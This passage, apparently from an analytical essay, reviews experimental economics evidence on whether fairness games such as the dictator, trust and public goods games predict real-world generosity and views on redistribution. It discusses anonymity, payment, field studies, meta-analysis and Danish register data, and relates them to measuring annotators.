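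Cherry and colleagues describe these dictators as more self-interested than those in previous studies, but other descriptions fit the behaviour equally well. When the only options are to give or to keep, someone who cares about nobody else and someone who believes that effort deserves its reward will both keep everything, and both will get a low β. Yet they might disagree sharply about paying a lazy person and a hard-working one the same amount. A weight estimated from windfall money therefore misses a distinction that could matter a great deal when people judge how others should be treated.

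### Hiding the dictator from the researcher

Players in an ordinary dictator game do not know each other, but the researcher knows what each one did. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that some dictators give because they worry about looking greedy to the researcher or want to be invited to the next experiment. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991; journal version 1994) describes the procedure they devised, now called double-blind, which made it impossible for anyone to link a gift to a person.

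One participant acted as monitor and handed out 14 unmarked envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of blank paper, and two held only paper. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room, removed ten items in any mix of bills and slips, and sealed the rest, so that every envelope came back equally thick. The monitor took the envelopes to the recipients in another room. A recipient who found only paper could not tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or had never been given any.

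In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of the 36 dictators left nothing, and 84 percent left nothing or a single dollar. Two left $5, and one left $9. In ordinary laboratory versions of the game, more than 60 percent of dictators usually give something, according to figures List cites. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that generosity in these games comes mainly from people's expectations about how others will react, and little from a private preference for equity.

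However, the procedure changed several things at once. The two envelopes without money hid dictators from the researcher but also gave them an excuse in the recipient's eyes, and the cardboard box made the arrangement rather conspicuous. In 1996, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared four versions of the procedure, which are described in EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics. The first and most anonymous was the original. The second removed the paid monitor and the envelopes of blank paper. In the third, the experimenter opened each envelope at a desk and so learned who had given what. In the fourth, dictators filled in a form and collected their money directly from the experimenter. Offers rose overall as anonymity weakened, but most pairs of versions did not differ significantly, so the study does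 not show which safeguard mattered most.

Giving can also fall this much without removing the audience. In another of the 1991 experiments, the dictators won their role in a quiz on current events, and the game was presented as a sale in which they set the price. They also gave little, and their giving did not differ statistically significantly from that of the double-blind dictators.

*Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* reports an experiment in a shopping mall in which dictators agreed to let the researchers film their decisions and show them on the internet. Gifts were high compared with those in other experiments. A fair number of people gave away the entire sum, but a fair number also kept all of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an audience adds a similar amount to everyone's gift, but it does not refute that idea, because the experiment did not measure what the same people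 would have given in private.

### Paid and unpaid answers

Playing a fairness game for real money with thousands of annotators would be expensive, so a developer would be tempted to ask them what they would do with imaginary money. Their answers would cost them no money, as in annotation. Economists have generally distrusted such questions because they think people answer carelessly or try to look good without giving up any money.

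Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) tested both suspicions in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*. They asked 1,195 British residents on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to divide £1 with a stranger. One group divided real money, another had a one-in-ten chance that their division would be carried out, and the third was told that the payments were hypothetical. If unpaid people answer carelessly, their answers should vary more.

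Answers in the hypothetical group clustered more tightly around the equal split than those in the paid groups, but the average gift was nearly identical in all three groups, at around 42 percent of the pound. People in the hypothetical group were about ten percentage points more likely to give between 40 and 60 percent. Purely selfish answers were about as common as in the paid groups. The main decrease was in the share of people who gave everything away, which was two to three percentage points lower.

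A pound may be too little to matter. In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. The hypothetical group gave 41.1 percent, almost as before, and the group with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42.4 percent. People dividing real money gave only 31.4 percent, close to the 28.3 percent found in a large meta-analysis of dictator games. Their answers again varied more than those of the hypothetical group.

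The two experiments differed in more than the stake. The later participants were on average more than twelve years older and did not first complete tasks about risk and patience. But the unpaid and one-in-ten groups behaved much like their counterparts in 2021, so age or the shorter session is unlikely to explain why only the paid group became less generous. Payment was assigned at random within each experiment, so these differences do not affect the comparison between paid and unpaid answers within either one.

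Many people in the hypothetical group may have thought the money was real. In a further study of 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues varied the wording and asked participants how likely it was that anyone would receive money. Among those who read that payments were hypothetical, fewer than 30 percent were sure that nobody would be paid, and the average guess was a 30 percent chance of payment. Asking people to imagine the situation worked even worse. Only the statement that the money was unfortunately not real convinced most of those who read it. The journal version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that this confusion may be why hypothetical and paid games often give similar results. If so, the true effect of payment could be larger than the ten-point gap at £5.

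### Dictators who do not know they are in an experiment

In a study published in 2013, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer gave away casino chips at bus stops in Las Vegas. The psychologist Kurzban's commentary *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes the set-up. A man hurrying to the airport offered $20 in chips to somebody waiting alone for a bus, while an accomplice stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one condition the man just handed over the chips, and in another he added that the person could split them with the bystander. None of the 60 people in these two conditions gave the bystander any chips.

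Other people at bus stops in the area agreed to take part in a study and divided chips of the same value in private. Most of them shared, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016). The summary also reports that, typically, almost two-thirds of dictators in laboratory games offer something and the average offer is 28 percent. Kurzban writes that if the method is sound, dictator giving is due entirely to people knowing they are in an experiment, though he warns against making too much of one study.

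None of the 60 people shared, so the true rate of sharing in that situation is probably below 5 percent. But the two conditions differed in more than whether people knew about the study. *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the paper's description of the announced game, in which the researcher gave each person one envelope marked "KEEP" and another marked "GIVE", a strong hint that they could share. The people who did not know about the study had to raise the subject of the free money themselves with a stranger who had just returned from a phone call, and they had about 30 seconds before the researchers revealed themselves. Guido Biele, commenting on Decision Science News, objected that a laboratory game introduces the recipient as someone with a part in the windfall, whereas this bystander had no obvious connection to it. The result shows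 that people rarely share a lucky find with a bystander, but it is unclear how much of the gap between the conditions comes from not being observed.

Stoop (2013), in *From the lab to the field*, isolated that factor much better. He put transparent envelopes in 80 letterboxes in the Dutch city of Tilburg. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer for helping the university, and had the volunteer's address and a real postmark on it, so that it looked misdelivered. Another 240 people received such an envelope as part of an announced study: 80 students in a laboratory, 80 townspeople in a laboratory, and 80 townspeople who read the instructions at home. Like the people who had found one in their letterbox, they had to post or deliver the envelope themselves if they wanted the volunteer to have it. They knew that nobody could trace the envelope to them.

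About half the people in every group sent on the full €10. Stoop (2012), an earlier version covering the first 40 people in each group, reports how many envelopes arrived with money in them: 23 from the students, 17 from townspeople in the laboratory, 16 from townspeople at home and 20 from people who did not know about the study. In the full sample, the differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.23).

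The groups may still have differed, because with 80 people in each, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is around 15 percentage points. Stoop calculates that he would have needed 577 people per group to confirm a gap of 7.5 points, about the gap he saw between the laboratory groups and the unaware group. But an effect close to the size of the one in Las Vegas would have been obvious.

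The most likely reason for the contrast is ownership. The chips in Las Vegas belonged to whoever received them, while the notes in Tilburg belonged to a named volunteer, and returning someone's post takes honesty as much as generosity. Stoop suggests that the volunteer's right to the money may have outweighed any effect of scrutiny. He also points out that the announced groups were already anonymous, and that anyone who kept the money knew exactly how much the volunteer had lost. His experiment is good evidence that laboratory behaviour can match field behaviour when the tasks are nearly identical, but weaker evidence about the standard dictator game, in which nobody has a prior claim to the money.

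### What a change in the average leaves open

In the experiments by List, Stoop, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues, each person did only one version of the task. The experiments can therefore show that giving differed between versions, but not which people would have given a different amount in another version. Simple arithmetic on List's figures shows how much this leaves unknown.

If the give-only and take-$1 students are typical of the same population, 71 percent of people would give in the first version and 35 percent in the second. If everyone who gives when taking is possible would also give when it isn't, then 35 percent give in both versions, 36 percent give only in the first, and the correlation between giving in the two versions is 0.47. At the other extreme, the two groups of givers overlap as little as the percentages allow, so only 6 percent give in both versions and the correlation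 is −0.88. List's data are equally compatible with both cases and with everything in between. The negative extreme is far-fetched, but a correlation of zero is well within the range, and it is also possible for people's order of generosity to stay the same across the two versions.

The taking experiments therefore leave open whether fairness weights can rank people. Hana's β has meaning only relative to a menu, but if everyone faces the same menu and her β is higher than her neighbour's, the reason for the difference may or may not carry over to other situations.

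A change in the average can also make a ranking less informative by pushing people onto the same answer. Even if nobody overtook anybody in the take-$1 version, its correlation with giving in the give-only version would be only 0.47, because a yes-or-no measure leaves so many people tied. If only 10 percent give, as in the take-$5 version, the highest possible correlation falls to 0.21. In Las Vegas nobody shared, so there was no ranking to compare. Ties are also common when people are generous. More than 60 percent of the Prolific participants who divided £1 chose exactly half, so two picked at random would tie at the equal split more than a third of the time.

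Hypothetical payment leads even more people to choose half, which makes it harder to tell them apart. Fehr and Charness recommend allocation tasks that vary the price of giving. These would help because they can separate people who all choose half when each pound given costs them a pound.

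## Studies that compare the same people in games and in the field

To learn whether people who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere, researchers have to observe the same people in both settings. They can then compute a lab-field correlation, the correlation across people between behaviour in a game and behaviour outside it. Economists have done this with shrimp fishermen, volunteer firefighters, business students and many others. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, point out that most such studies used only one version of a game or one kind of real-life behaviour. Those studies can't show what a different game or behaviour would have revealed. Researchers tried to find out with an experiment in London that used many of each.

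### A week at the London School of Economics

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) recruited 363 volunteers, mostly current and former University of London students, for *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. Each was to visit the laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as donating blood, carrying a stranger's belongings or looking after a neighbour's pets without pay.

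On the second day the participants played seven games, once each, and received their earnings from one game picked at random. They played two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game, all with stakes of £10. The games involved eight kinds of decision, four of which everybody made: how much to give as a dictator, whether to accept £5 out of £10, how much to return to someone who had sent them £5 (which the researchers tripled), and how much to contribute to the group. Half the participants also made an ultimatum offer and sent money in a trust game, and the other half responded to those offers and transfers.

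On the third day, participants chose between consumer products for an hour, as a pretext for the field test that followed. Each collected £30 for the week, always in the same mix of notes and coins, so that everyone had small change. They left about three minutes apart, and outside a research assistant approached each of them with one of five requests.

| Request | People | Share who agreed or gave | Correlation with dictator gift |
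|---|---|---|---|
| Carry two bulky, light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Donate to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.25 |
| Donate to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.20 |
| Donate to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% | −0.05 |

In the games, people behaved much as they do in other experiments. Thirty-seven percent of dictators gave nothing and a quarter gave half. Players were fairly consistent from one game to the next. The dictator gift correlated at 0.50 with the amount returned in the trust game and at 0.36 with the contribution to the public good, so the games measured some difference between people that lasted at least an hour.

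Behaviour in the games was only weakly related to behaviour in the field. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez correlated the eight decisions with behaviour in the five situations, and with a sixth measure that pooled the three requests for donations. Of these 48 correlations, one was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the 2.4 expected by chance. It was a correlation of 0.54 between the amount sent in the trust game and donations to the children's charity. They think this result was probably due to chance, since there is no theoretical reason for that pair to be more closely related than the others.

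The published version has slightly different figures. *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary by Galizzi's department at LSE, reports that one of 40 correlations was significant, and that none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Leaving out the pooled measure would account for the drop from 48 correlations to 40. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, still conclude that the games explain behaviour in the field poorly.

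The games correlated slightly better with the questionnaire. People who gave more in the dictator game reported somewhat more helpful acts in the past (a correlation of 0.20), as did people who returned more in the second trust game (0.20) or contributed more to the public good (0.14). Giving in the dictator game was almost unrelated to the three items about money (0.04), which is odd because the only way to help in that game is to give money.

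### How much the null result rules out

Although the experiment was large, each comparison included few people, because each participant faced only one of the five requests and about a quarter have no field data. With 50 people, a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.39 or more. A true correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant about one time in six at that sample size. For the four decisions that only half the participants made, each comparison includes roughly 22 to 37 people, and only a true correlation above 0.5 would be reasonably certain to be detected.

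The box-carrying result is even weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because 44 of the 50 people carried the boxes and the comparison is between the six who refused and everyone else. A person might refuse because of a bad back or a train to catch, and one or two such people would be enough to hide a difference in generosity. Some of the game decisions were also poor measures. About one responder in seven turned down exactly half the money, which no pair of fairness weights in Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain. People's decisions in the two ultimatum games hardly correlated with each other (0.09), even though the offers in the first game varied.

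However, the 40 comparisons are more informative together than individually. If the true correlations had all been around 0.4, more than half should have been significant. If they had all been 0.14, about five or six should have been. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found one significant correlation, and the 40 correlations average 0.06. Many of the comparisons include the same people, so the chance inclusion of a few unusual participants could lower the whole count. The evidence is therefore strong against large correlations but only suggestive against small ones.

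The pooled donations are the best test for readers interested in fairness weights, because they include about 180 people's gifts both in the dictator game and to a cause. The correlation between the two is −0.06, with a margin of error of about ±0.15. Pooling may have obscured the relationship slightly, because people gave different amounts to the three causes. The average of the three separate correlations, weighted by the number of people in each, is −0.01, and the upper end of its margin of error is 0.14. A strong link between giving in this game and giving to a collector would have shown up in these data.

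The requests also differed from the games in ways that could change how people rank in generosity. The dictator game was anonymous, whereas outside the lab a person in a university T-shirt asked for money face to face, soon after the participant had collected £30. Someone who gives only when watched would have looked mean in the game on the second day and kind when asked on the third. The result is therefore evidence against using an anonymous game to predict how people answer a direct request, but weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody watches.

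### Studies of one game and one behaviour

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed 27 comparisons by other researchers, dating from 2000 to 2014. By their summary, eight of these found a correlation, five found none and 14 had mixed results.

Two of the studies compared behaviour in games with gifts to university causes. Benz and Meier (2008) ran dictator games in which 182 students at the University of Zurich could give to a social fund or a charity. Gifts in the charity version correlated weakly with the same students' donations to two university funds for needy or foreign students. Baran, Sapienza and Zingales (2010) had 462 MBA students in Chicago play a trust game and found that their behaviour predicted whether they gave money to their university.

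Dean Karlan (2005) studied 864 women who belonged to a village bank in Ayacucho, Peru. Those who returned more money in a trust game were better at repaying their loans. Those who sent more were worse at repaying them, and contributions to a public good did not predict repayment. The result for senders makes more sense if some of them liked to gamble than if sending money measures a social virtue.

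Other researchers studied shared natural resources, which seem a natural match for the public goods game. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) measured the holes in the shrimp traps and nets of 114 fishermen at a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Fishermen who contributed more in the game used traps and nets with bigger holes, which let young shrimp escape and leave more for everybody. In Ethiopia, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) found that groups of forest users with more conditional cooperators managed their forest better and spent more time guarding it. But in Sierra Leone, Voors and colleagues (2012) compared 453 villagers' play in a public goods game with a survey measure of their contributions to a village project fund, and concluded that the game had no predictive power.

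The sample in Ethiopia consisted of 49 groups, and a correlation between groups can be high even when the game predicts individual behaviour poorly. Averaging over a group cancels out much of the random variation in individual choices. Groups also influence their members, so a person in a cooperative group may guard the forest whatever their own preferences are. A developer therefore could not rely on this kind of result to rank individual annotators.

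The median sample was larger in the five null studies (188 people or groups) than in the eight positive ones (about 130). If the correlations were real and similar everywhere, the larger studies should have found them more often.

Games do not predict field behaviour much better when the two are similar. Contributing to a village fund is one of the closest everyday equivalents of a public goods game. Lamba and Mace (2011) studied behaviour even closer to a game, observing how 413 villagers in central India shared out salt, and found no correlation with the villagers' contributions in a public goods game.

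The kind of field measure may better explain why results differ. Several of the positive studies used measures that reflect months of a person's work, such as fishing gear, the stability of trading relationships or the catch on each trip. Studies that relied on survey questions found weaker links. When Glaeser and colleagues (2000) asked 196 Harvard undergraduates about their attitudes to trust, ten of the 12 questions were unrelated to how much the students sent in a trust game. In a German sample of 429 adults, the same was true of five questions out of six. Measures such as the mesh of a fishing net may work better because they reflect many days of behaviour, rather than one response to a request outside a laboratory. That fits the somewhat better results for the 20-item questionnaire in London, and Navarro-Martínez and Wang later found that games predict much better when researchers add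 up many decisions. There are exceptions, such as a study in five Indian villages where a trust game did not predict who invested in soil and water conservation or helped to maintain it.

A less flattering explanation is that researchers had several chances to find a relationship in each study. In Vermont, dictator games predicted who was a volunteer firefighter and how many hours of training the volunteers reported, but not the hours they reported spending on calls or how often records showed they turned out. Among factory workers in Ghana, a firm's productivity was related to the share of workers who returned a lot in a trust game, but not to the average amount returned. In Israeli kibbutzim, cooperation was associated with synagogue attendance among men but not among women. Any of these patterns may be real, but a few positive results among many tests could also arise by chance.

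### An average correlation of 0.14

The 2019 article also combines the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. According to LSE's summary, it covers all published and unpublished studies with data on how the same kinds of games relate to behaviour outside the laboratory. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) state in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7 percent of the lab-field correlations reported in the meta-analysis were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14.

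With a correlation of 0.14, behaviour in the games accounts for 2 percent of the variation in field behaviour. Someone who used the game results to guess which of two people would behave more generously in the field would be right about 54 percent of the time.

The share of correlations that are significant, here 39.7 percent, depends on sample size as well as on the strength of the relationship. If every true correlation were exactly 0.14 and every study had about 150 participants, about 40 percent of the results would be significant. With 400 participants, the share would be 80 percent. The 39.7 percent is therefore compatible with a weak link in every study or with a few strong links among many that are zero. LSE's summary, which rounds the figure to "only" a third, reads as if the remaining correlations were all zero.

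Publication bias may also have inflated both numbers. Researchers are more likely to write up positive results than null ones, and journals are more likely to accept them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that the bias is worse than usual for studies of this kind. When a game fails to predict some behaviour, a referee can always object that nobody should have expected it to, which makes the paper hard to publish.

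To see how much selective reporting could matter, suppose the true correlation is 0.05 in every study and each study has 100 participants. About 7 percent of the studies would find a significant positive correlation, and these correlations would average 0.24. If researchers reported all of these studies and only a tenth of the rest, the reported correlations would average about 0.13 and 44 percent of them would be significant, close to the real figures. Such strict selection seems unlikely, given how many null and mixed results the 2015 review contains. If researchers reported a third of the rest instead of a tenth, the average would be about 0.07 and only 19 percent would be significant.

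Including unpublished studies reduces publication bias, but a meta-analysis still misses correlations that researchers computed and never wrote down. In psychology, Kvarven and colleagues (2019) compared 15 meta-analyses with large preregistered replications and found that the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average. The usual statistical corrections for bias did little to close the gap. In economics, Gechert and colleagues found statistically significant publication bias in 17 of 24 meta-analyses. Neither review was about games, so dividing 0.14 by three would not give a valid estimate. Still, the true average correlation between a single game, scored in the usual way, and a single behaviour is more likely to be below 0.14 than above it. Measurement noise lowers the observed correlation, so correcting for it could reveal a stronger link between the underlying traits.

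The average correlation of 0.14 covers comparisons between these games and behaviours such as beer drinking, voting for parent representatives at a school and registering books in a library. It could mean that every pair of game and behaviour has a correlation of 0.14, or that a third of the pairs have a correlation of 0.42 and the rest have none. In the second case, no pair would have the average correlation, and it would be more useful to know whether a given behaviour belongs to that third. A developer who expected a correlation of 0.14 for annotators would be assuming that judging outputs is typical of the behaviours studied, even though annotators give up no money of their own.

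The meta-analysis is several years old, and no newer one seems to have replaced it. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) still refers readers to it.

### Which behaviour a game ought to predict

Pisor and colleagues wrote their defence of games in village research partly as an answer to Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez. Pisor and colleagues argue that the classic games leave out context on purpose, so it is unsurprising when people act differently in settings that have it. They also say that no one should expect data from one experimental setting to generalise to an unlimited number of real ones, just as anthropologists don't expect people to behave the same way in a market and a church.

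Their example comes from Colombia, where one of them asked villagers to distribute coins among photographs of people they knew and to say whom they had given things to in daily life. Villagers tended to give to relatives, friends and people from their own village, both in the game and in daily life. The game thus captured something about whom people help, but this result doesn't show whether the villagers who gave away the most coins were also the most generous in daily life.

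The objection is fair, but it leaves open which settings count. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did not want to tie each game to one situation, and thought a strict match was nearly impossible with games that have no context. But they did suggest some loose links. Altruism should matter for the boxes, the phone and the children's charity, cooperation for the environmental charity, and reciprocity for the request to support the laboratory, which had just paid the participants.

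By that standard, the dictator game failed three tests, with correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and −0.25, and the public goods game failed one, with a correlation of 0.02. But the amount people returned in the second trust game had a correlation of 0.29 with their donations to the laboratory. This correlation was just short of significant on its own, and the relationship was clearly significant in a regression that included other decisions. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez say the result may well be spurious, and with this many tests they may be right. But this is one of the few pairs they had reason to expect would be related, and they treat it much like the other trust game result, for which they had no such reason.

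Navarro-Martinez and Pirla argue that researchers throughout the literature can explain any result after the fact. If a game fails to predict a behaviour, its defenders can say it was never meant to, and if it succeeds, the researcher can find an analogy between the two. The pair therefore set out to record what specialists expect, so that later results can be compared with those expectations.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla began with the five most prestigious economics journals and found 52 papers that used the four standard games without added context or field data. Thirty-four mentioned a real setting to which the results might apply. These settings included couples bargaining over the household budget, friends splitting a restaurant bill, sibling rivalry, and the choice of tattoos and piercings. They sorted the settings into 22 categories.

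They then had a language model, GPT-4o, do the same for six more journals, after testing it on the papers from the top five. In the test, the model selected 52 papers, as the researchers had, but only 33 were the same. It found a claim about the real world in 87 percent of its papers, compared with 65 percent for the researchers. The order of the categories was still similar, with a correlation of 0.81. In the six new journals, the model selected 433 papers and found such a claim in 382 of them.

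Finally, 89 people from the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, the main society of experimental economists, named field behaviours they thought were closely related to each game. They also rated the 22 categories and two decoys, saving for retirement and avoiding financial information, which have little to do with other people. The decoys came last, which suggests that the respondents took the task seriously.

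The experts' combined rankings make sense. Charity comes first for the dictator game, with almost half of the experts' suggestions, and negotiations come first for the ultimatum game. Investment and finance rank second for the trust game, and environmental policy ranks third for the public goods game. Readers can use the rankings to check whether specialists would have expected a reported correlation, and the table does this for some of the results above. Assigning a study to a category takes some judgement, especially for the village fund, which could also count as charity.

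| Study | Game and field behaviour | Category and its rank for that game | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and Meier | Dictator; donations to student funds | Charity, 1st | Weak |
| Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez | Dictator; three requests for donations | Charity, 1st | None |
| Karlan | Trust, money returned; loan repayment | Finance, 2nd | Yes |
| Fehr and Leibbrandt | Public goods; shrimp traps | Environmental policy, 3rd | Yes |
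| Voors and colleagues | Public goods; village fund | Group dynamics, 1st | None |
| Baran and colleagues | Trust; donations to university | Charity, 14th | Yes |
| Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez | Trust, money sent; children's charity | Charity, 14th | Yes |

In this small selection, the experts' expectations do not predict which results were positive. Two of the positive results are in a category that ranks 14th out of 22 for the game used, which is a reason to doubt them until somebody replicates them. The most expected pair, the dictator game and charity, did poorly in both studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez later found a much stronger link for that pair, but only after changing the game to resemble the request.

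The guide has limits that its makers only partly acknowledge. It records what economists believe about the games, and most of the experts had used the games in their research. More than four in five also knew at least something of the literature on external validity, so their expectations may partly repeat earlier findings. Authors also have an incentive to mention real settings, because it makes their experiments sound important. Some of the categories are so broad that almost any result would fit, and the model placed 59 percent of the papers with a real-world claim under "political and social issues".

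A ranking of categories therefore can't prevent people from explaining results after the fact. To prevent that, researchers have to name the game, the behaviour and the expected direction of the correlation before they collect the data. The guide would be little help in testing the games on annotators, because none of its 22 categories covers judging between outcomes for other people. The nearest is perhaps legal proceedings, which ranks 13th for the dictator game.

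## Population studies linking fairness weights to donations and political views

The London experiment included donations from only about 180 people, so a weak correlation could easily have gone undetected. Denmark's population registers allow a much larger test because researchers can link people's choices in an experiment to their tax records. Epper and colleagues used the registers to compare the inequality aversion of about 9,000 Danes with their donations to charity and their views on redistribution.

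Statistics Denmark drew a random sample of around 40,000 people aged 20 to 64. The University of Copenhagen invited them through Denmark's official digital mailbox, and 23 percent took part. Each participant completed 20 tasks in random order, choosing in each one among 11 ways to divide money with an anonymous fellow participant. One of the 20 choices, picked at random, determined what they earned.

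The researchers calculated how much of the highest possible payoff each person gave up for the sake of equality, separately for tasks in which the person was ahead or behind. They then ranked everyone from 1 to 100 among people born in the same year. Ranking people by estimated fairness weights instead gave almost identical results.

Charities reported the donations directly to the tax agency, and taxpayers could not change the figures. About 21 percent of the participants had donated to an approved charity. The main analysis includes only donations to humanitarian aid, which 12.4 percent made in 2017. After the experiment, participants also rated the statement "The government should do more to reduce differences in income levels" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted the 55 percent who answered 4 or higher as supporters. Some of these people may have been neutral, since 4 is the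 midpoint, but the conclusions were the same when the researchers used people's relative positions on the scale.

### Why minding being behind should reduce donations

With more than two people, Fehr and Schmidt's formula multiplies α by the average amount by which others are ahead, and β by the average amount by which others are behind. Each average includes all the other people, counting those who are not ahead as zero in the first and those who are not behind as zero in the second.

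Suppose Mette has 50 kroner, Aksel has 20 and Karen has 80. Mette can give one krone to a charity that turns it into three for Aksel. Alternatively, the government can tax Mette one krone and Karen four, and pass all five to Aksel.

| | Mette | Aksel | Karen | Mette's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 − 15α − 15β |
| Donation | 49 | 23 | 80 | 49 − 15.5α − 13β |
| Tax | 49 | 25 | 76 | 49 − 13.5α − 12β |

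The donation brings Mette closer to Aksel, which she likes if she is averse to being ahead, but it also leaves her further behind Karen. She donates only if 2β exceeds 1 + α/2. With a β of 0.6, she gives if her α is 0.2 and keeps the krone if her α is 0.6. The tax narrows both gaps, so a higher α or β makes her more likely to support it. Aversion to disadvantageous inequality should therefore increase support for redistribution and reduce donations, whereas aversion to advantageous inequality should increase both.

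All four of these predictions held. The figures below are the differences, in percentage points, between the least and the most averse people.

| Aversion and outcome | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advantageous; donated to aid | +8.9 | +7.9 |
| Disadvantageous; donated to aid | −8.7 | −5.6 |
| Advantageous; supports redistribution | +13.9 | +9.8 |
| Disadvantageous; supports redistribution | +16.8 | +9.6 |

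The controls include the other type of aversion, income, wealth, schooling, beliefs about the causes of inequality, patience, attitude to risk, family circumstances and municipality. The two types of aversion have opposite effects on donations with or without these controls. However, the negative effect shrinks from 8.7 to 5.7 points when the researchers add wealth, length of education and school grades to a regression that already includes income. Part of the raw difference therefore seems to reflect schooling, since Danes with more education and better grades donate more.

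Spite could also explain the signs of the coefficients. Spiteful people, unlike inequality-averse people, do not mind being ahead. They give little to charity and may enjoy seeing the rich taxed. The regressions treat the effects of the two aversions as additive, so they do not show whether disliking being behind reduces donations among people who also dislike being ahead.

The pattern was similar for questions about government help for particular groups, such as the poor, the unemployed and the disabled. People averse to being ahead were more likely to support such help. Aversion to being behind mostly made no statistically significant difference, which makes sense if people with this aversion care more about the distance to those above them than about the needs of those below.

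### From percentage points to correlations

An effect of nine percentage points seems fairly large when only 12.4 percent of people donate. It can be compared with the lab-field correlations in other studies by multiplying this difference between the bottom and top of the ranking by the ranking's standard deviation, then dividing by the outcome's standard deviation.

The ranking spreads people evenly from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√12, or 0.289. If a share p of people donate, the standard deviation of donating is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.330 when p is 0.124. The correlation between aversion to advantageous inequality and donating is therefore 0.089 × 0.289 / 0.330, or about 0.08, and the correlation for aversion to disadvantageous inequality is −0.08.

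Support for redistribution has a standard deviation of 0.498, since 54.9 percent are in favour. The same calculation gives correlations with support of 0.08 for aversion to advantageous inequality and 0.10 for aversion to disadvantageous inequality. If the regression effects are treated as straight-line slopes, using both aversions together gives a slightly higher correlation of about 0.12 for either outcome, which accounts for roughly 1.4 percent of the variation.

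With almost 9,000 people, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.02, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the correlations are of very little use for making predictions about any one person. About 8 percent of the people least averse to being ahead donated to humanitarian aid, compared with 17 percent of the most averse, so the best guess for every participant is that they did not donate. Given one donor and one non-donor, a researcher who guessed that the donor was the person more averse to being ahead would be right about 57 percent of the time.

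The correlation is weak partly because the outcome is yes-or-no. Even if the 12.4 percent who donated had been exactly the 12.4 percent most averse to being ahead, the correlation would have been only 0.57. If willingness to give follows a bell curve and people donate when theirs passes some threshold, a correlation of 0.08 with donating implies one of about 0.13 with willingness itself. That is close to the average of 0.14 in the meta-analysis of lab-field studies. The London result for pooled donations is too imprecise to rule out a correlation of 0.08. The Danish study thus suggests that the link between games and giving is real but about as weak as the earlier literature implied.

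Epper and colleagues describe their effects as large compared with those of other predictors, which is accurate for donations. With all controls, moving from the bottom to the top of the income ranking raises the chance of donating by 4.5 points, a smaller change than either aversion produces. Patience and attitude to risk make almost no difference. But income is a poor predictor of who donates, so having a larger effect than income is weak evidence that an aversion matters much. For redistribution, income has more than twice the effect of either aversion, and beliefs about what causes inequality have about four times the effect, a difference of 41.6 points.

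### Ballot proposals and votes

Swiss citizens vote on individual proposals several times a year, so researchers can ask about redistribution separately from party loyalty. In *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) surveyed 815 voters in 2017 about four proposals: minimum tax rates for the rich, a cap on the highest salary in a company at 20 times the lowest, a minimum wage, and an unconditional basic income. All four were identical or similar to proposals from recent national ballots. They scored each answer as 1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for "don't know", and averaged the four scores to measure a person's support for redistribution.

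The same people completed 14 paid allocation tasks, and an algorithm used their choices to sort them into inequality-averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish types. The altruists would pay to help someone who had less, but not to reduce the payoff of someone who had more. After adjusting for income, education and other personal characteristics, support for redistribution was 0.32 standard deviations higher among inequality-averse people than among selfish people, and 0.27 standard deviations higher among altruists than among selfish people.

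Given the sizes of the three groups, these effects amount to a correlation of roughly 0.11, although they look larger than the Danish ones. They are differences between the selfish type, only 15 percent of the sample, and two much larger types that hardly differed from each other in average support. A regression that added income, beliefs about effort and luck, trust and many other characteristics still accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in support.

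Fehr and colleagues found much stronger effects among people with above-median incomes, at 57 percent of a standard deviation for the inequality-averse and 43 percent for the altruists. Among people with lower incomes, the differences were small and not statistically significant. This fits a simple model in which poorer people want redistribution out of self-interest, so concern for others changes their views little. But the Danish researchers split their much larger sample into three income groups and found no systematic variation in the effects. The Swiss result also depends on the answers of about 120 selfish people spread across the income range. It may be real, since the two studies used different proposals and measures, but the Danish evidence is a reason to doubt it.

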